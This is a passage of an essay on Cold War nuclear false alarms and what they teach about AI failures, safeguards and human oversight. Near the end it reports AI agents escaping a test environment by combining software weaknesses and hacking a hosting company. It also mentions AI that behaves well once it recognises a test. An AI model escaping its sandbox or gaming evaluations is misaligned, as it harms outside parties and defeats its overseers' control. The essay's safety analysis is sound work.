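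Russia's plans also made a quick launch unlikely. Hoffman reported that Russia still had a policy of launch on warning, which would give its president about eight minutes to decide. But Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that Russia did not rely on this option in peacetime. Its radars stand close to the targets they protect, so satellites and radars together might confirm an attack only 10 to 17 minutes before the first impact, compared with the 20 to 25 minutes American commanders would usually have. Podvig believes that Soviet planners therefore assumed an attack would come only during a crisis, when they would have time to raise their forces' readiness.

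In January 1995 there was no crisis. The year before, Russia had agreed with the United States and Britain to stop aiming missiles at each other. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" Yeltsin's senior officers told him he had to launch, but none of the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected supports this. Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a leading Russian military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger.

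Podvig's argument is convincing for the conditions of 1995, but he accepts that nothing would physically stop Russia from attempting a launch on warning. Postol told Hoffman that the incident was worrying because forces were on high alert when there was no crisis, and asked what it would be like when tensions were high. Postol's point is a stronger reason for concern than Pry's claim because it does not depend on what Yeltsin did with the briefcase.

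### Launch notices and shared warning data

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals. The 1988 agreement did not cover scientific rockets, and Norway had no similar arrangement with Moscow.

After the incident, Norway's ambassador and a Russian deputy foreign minister declared the matter closed. Smithsonian magazine says the United States and Russia redesigned their notification procedures, but gives no details. The next known test came in January 1999, when Russia detected another Norwegian research rocket that Norway had announced in advance, and a military spokesman calmly confirmed it was no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *NORWEGIAN MISSILE LAUNCH A “ROUTINE” EVENT THIS TIME* (1999).

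At a summit in September 1998, Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed on a more ambitious plan to share early warning data. American and Russian officers would sit together in Moscow, each side with its own warning displays, and could check that neither system showed an attack. The two countries ran a temporary version over the New Year of 2000, in case the date change caused computer faults. But the permanent Joint Data Exchange Center had not opened when Podvig wrote about it in 2006, and it still has not.

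Experts disagreed about how much the centre would have helped. Podvig wrote in 2004 that such cooperation would probably have helped to identify the Norwegian rocket. Forden reported that American defence officials expected only one benefit in a case like 1995, that the launch notice would have been easier to pass on. That would have been a real gain, since that step had failed in 1995. Podvig and Forden both doubted that the centre would work in a serious crisis, when neither side would trust the other's data. Podvig also warned that sharing data could create a new danger, because Russian officers might suspect a trick if Russia's sensors showed an attack and the American displays did not.

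*На грани ядерной войны* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, describes the treaties limiting nuclear arsenals as having collapsed. The 1988 agreement on launch notices is separate from those treaties. When Russia suspended New START, the last of them, in February 2023, its foreign ministry said it would keep sending the notices. Norwegian research rockets still fall outside the 1988 agreement. More than 25 years after the incident, Chatham House found that Russia and Norway had no notification system like the one between Moscow and Washington.

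## What do these false alarms show about AI failures?

The false alarms show that people may act on a machine's errors even when they have good evidence that the machine is wrong. They also show that independent evidence can stop people from doing anything irreversible. The cases are much weaker evidence about how often safeguards will fail, or about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### Who compares these alarms with AI

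In 2023 Podvig reconstructed the alarms of June 1980 from declassified documents to see what they could teach about AI. Contrary to a popular view, he concluded that having a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve any action based on a machine's output, is no guarantee against AI errors causing a nuclear launch. SAC's officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave weight to a display of random numbers. He then imagined the same display showing an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

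In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) used the alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 to ask how far society should depend on computers. Borning wrote that computers, including the AI systems of the time, lacked common sense and usually gave no sign that they had gone beyond their limits. The article also repeats the doubtful "99.9 percent" figure for 1960 and blames the 1979 alarm on human error, which NORAD's inquiry never established.

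Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) cite the 1980 alarm in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* as a warning against AI systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set by people. They point out that people found the error only by comparing different warning systems. That is broadly right, but the case is a poor match for their conclusion because NORAD's computers had no power to act; an officer sent SAC's crews to their aircraft.

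*AI In The Line Of Fire* cites the 1979 alarm and the 1995 rocket as proof that human judgment is irreplaceable. The 1995 case is mixed evidence, since by Devyanin's account people also passed the alarm up the chain, partly because they feared missing a real attack.

Many recent authors use other cases. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's report of five American missiles. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, nuclear history can offer cautionary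 lessons even though AI is software, develops faster and is mostly in private hands.

### Four kinds of failure

Each false alarm resembles a different type of AI failure.

| Alarm | What went wrong | Comparable AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, the Moon | Engineers had not allowed for echoes from the Moon | A system meets an input its designers did not foresee and misreads it |
| November 1979, the simulated attack | Test data reached the live displays | A system treats material from a test as real |
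| June 1980, the faulty chip | NORAD sent corrupted messages to command posts that relied on them | One AI system passes an error to people or other systems that trust it |
| 1995, the Norwegian rocket | A radar tracked a real rocket, but its crew could not tell what it was for | A system detects an action correctly but misjudges the intention, for example by reporting a hired security tester as a criminal |

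These failures also need different remedies. In 1979 and 1980, officers could expose the error by comparing the incorrect displays with the sensors, which were right. That would not have worked in 1995, because the radar was correct and the missing information was in a diplomatic letter. Similarly, making an AI detector more accurate would not solve this problem if it had no way to get information about why someone was doing something.

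Failures like those of 1980 are especially relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell and colleagues warn that errors can cascade in such systems, as each step builds on earlier mistakes.

### The argument that safeguards will sometimes fail

The cases can also support a more general argument about AI, which has four premises:

1. AI systems will sometimes make dangerous errors, because nobody can foresee every situation they will meet.
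2. The safeguards meant to catch those errors have faults of their own.
3. Sometimes a system and its safeguards will fail together, by coincidence or because they share a weakness.
4. In some of those cases, people will have too little time or information to step in.

If all four premises are true, some dangerous errors will eventually get past every safeguard. The Moon alarm supports the first premise. The events of June 1980 support the second, because the software trap that NORAD had installed to catch false messages failed to stop the next one. The messages that NORAD sent to check its lines support the third, because they carried the false missile counts. The fourth has the least support, since people stepped in every time.

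The third premise matters most for anyone relying on several layers of protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has two safeguards and each misses 1 dangerous error in 100. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 1 error in 10,000. But if one in ten of the first safeguard's misses comes from a weakness that the second shares, both will miss about 1 error in 900, or eleven times as many.

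In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such combinations. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not expect. Tight coupling means that a process must finish within a certain time once it has started, according to AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

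NORAD's line checks fit this description well. So does the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off on 3 June 1980 after NORAD had ruled out an attack.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. Perrow himself seems to have found missile warning fairly reassuring. He used it as an example of independent sensors giving operators plenty of information, according to *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), a blog post quoting a review of the book.

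Accidents may also happen when every part works, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this kind of safety research to AI. The Moon alarm is an example, because the radar worked as designed. But not every AI system is necessarily heading for such an accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system must show how that system's parts interact.

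### Did the system work?

American officials drew a more comforting lesson. In the memo that Odom forwarded, Brown told Carter after the November 1979 alarm that "the systems worked as designed", because separate paths for warning data had let people override the computer's mistake.

Hart and Goldwater also concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had recognized that the machines' information was false. They called it prudent for SAC to send crews to their aircraft, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines does not commit them to a mission. Even Borning, a critic of relying on computers, thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles.

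The new alarms further weakened Brown's confidence in the computers, as he told Carter in the Department of Defense memo of June 1980. He called the situation "very serious", but he still trusted the people.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan replied that the outcome depended on circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if political relations had been much worse, officers might have launched bombers or gone further. Officials also preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or the wrong tape rather than the design of the command system. In his study of earlier close calls, including some from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Sagan gave much of the credit to luck and individuals' common sense.

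The coincidence that worried Sagan was quite possible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and Hart and Goldwater record that one looked unusual enough to cause a Threat Assessment Conference. Test data had entered the American warning system as real nine days earlier, and the faulty chip produced its first known false counts about ten weeks later.

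Borning describes a real case from November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when several false reports arrived together. In one night, the American military headquarters in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One American general reportedly feared that the reports would set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

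Podvig argues that people performed less well in June 1980 than the senators thought. On 3 June, NORAD gave an all-clear three minutes after the first false display and judged the information false 12 minutes after that. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer still called a Threat Assessment Conference. Podvig found no reasonable explanation for this, and he found it hard to justify SAC sounding the alert again on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing false messages. In his view, the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute had shaped both the officers' judgment and the checklists, which had no option for saying that the display was untrustworthy.

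According to Brown's June memo, however, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false counts. SAC's procedures required them to take precautions even when they had doubts. People therefore kept the error from causing anything irreversible, as the senators said, but their doubts did not prevent smaller steps.

An AI system with a human in the loop could have the same weakness if its operators had to act on doubtful warnings. Much would then depend on whether they could undo their first action, as crews could in 1980 by shutting down their engines.

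In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the operators had one minute to override the system but decided to trust it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the hazards of using AI in nuclear command.

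### How much does a clean record prove?

None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch, but the number of cases is too small to show that the risk was low. Assume that every alarm has the same probability *p* of ending in a launch, and that the alarms are independent. The probability of getting through *n* alarms without a launch is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest value of *p* that the record leaves possible at 95 percent confidence:

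*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

- **Threat Assessment Conferences:** there were 4 in 1979 and the first half of 1980, so *p* could be as high as 53 percent.
- **Possible-threat displays:** there were 147 in the same period, so *p* could be as high as 2 percent.

These are upper limits, and the true figures may be far lower. But even a 2 percent risk of launch per call would be alarming. Officers held 69 calls about possible threats in the first half of 1980, so the chance of at least one launch in those six months would have been about 75 percent.

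A longer record gives a tighter limit. No country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm in the 66 years since 1960. If each year counts as one trial, the upper limit on the risk at 95 percent confidence is about 4.4 percent a year. This record is also subject to a selection effect, because if a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to calculate the risk.

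The assumption that the events are alike and independent is clearly false. The four conferences followed a falling rocket body, a simulated attack, real Soviet launches and a faulty chip. The alarms of 3 and 6 June had the same cause. All the events happened in peacetime, so they are weak evidence about the risk in a crisis. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. None of the four conferences led to a launch, but in two of them military aircraft took off because of false data.

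AI companies face the same problem when they point to a record without disasters. Many uneventful trials do lower the upper limit on the risk, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat such a record as evidence of safety. But they are right to want separate safety evidence for each new generation of AI, since a more capable system is not simply another trial of the old one.

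### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that the faults at NORAD had no goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents, in which nobody realises that harm will follow, from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The false alarms were all accidents in this sense. NORAD's chip worked normally when engineers tested it later because its fault was intermittent, whereas a misaligned AI system might behave well in a test because it had recognised the test.

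An incident in July 2026 shows how AI failures can differ from the NORAD false alarms. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI technology. The AI agents had combined several software weaknesses to escape their test environment. As in November 1979, a test affected the outside world because engineers had not separated the two well enough. But the simulated attack at NORAD could not look for a way out. Before the AI agents escaped, one told the others that they were stuck and suggested looking for the answer online, according to a message quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

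According to the foundation's article, such failures are inevitable and can lead to better protection. NORAD's repairs after June 1980 partly support this, but its first fix after November 1979 did not stop test data from entering the system again the following March. The false alarms probably understate the danger from AI systems with goals, because a safeguard that misses a random fault is likely to do worse against a system searching for gaps.

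Missile warnings are also easier to check than many AI outputs, because satellites and radars can both confirm that a missile exists. An AI system's prediction of what a foreign leader intends has no equivalent test. Asking a second AI system may not help if both learned from the same data, or if the second starts from the first one's mistaken report. Similarly, an error check calculated after NORAD's faulty chip had corrupted the data would have missed the error. The comparison between false alarms and AI failures works better for AI outputs that people can test independently, such as a computer program or a measurement.

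Better software might also reduce the number of false alarms. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI could make early warning more accurate because it can process large amounts of data quickly. In the earlier illustration, cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its original level would raise the chance that an alarm meant a real attack from about 9 percent to about 50 percent. Fewer false alarms would also ease Brown's worry that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

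But the remaining false alarms would be more dangerous, because officers would have better reason to believe them and less practice in dismissing them. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, goes further in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, arguing that engineers cannot establish AI's safety well enough to allow it in nuclear command at all. The faults of June 1980 could have been fixed without AI. Borning points out that NORAD's messages lacked even the error checks that were standard at the time.

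### Government commitments on human control

In 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The United States has not rescinded its Biden-era declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The agreement with China does not rule out AI in the systems that inform the launch decision, where the Arms Control Association warns that it could give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. Advisers to NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, have warned that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. In June 1980 people controlled every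 decision, but the information they received was wrong.
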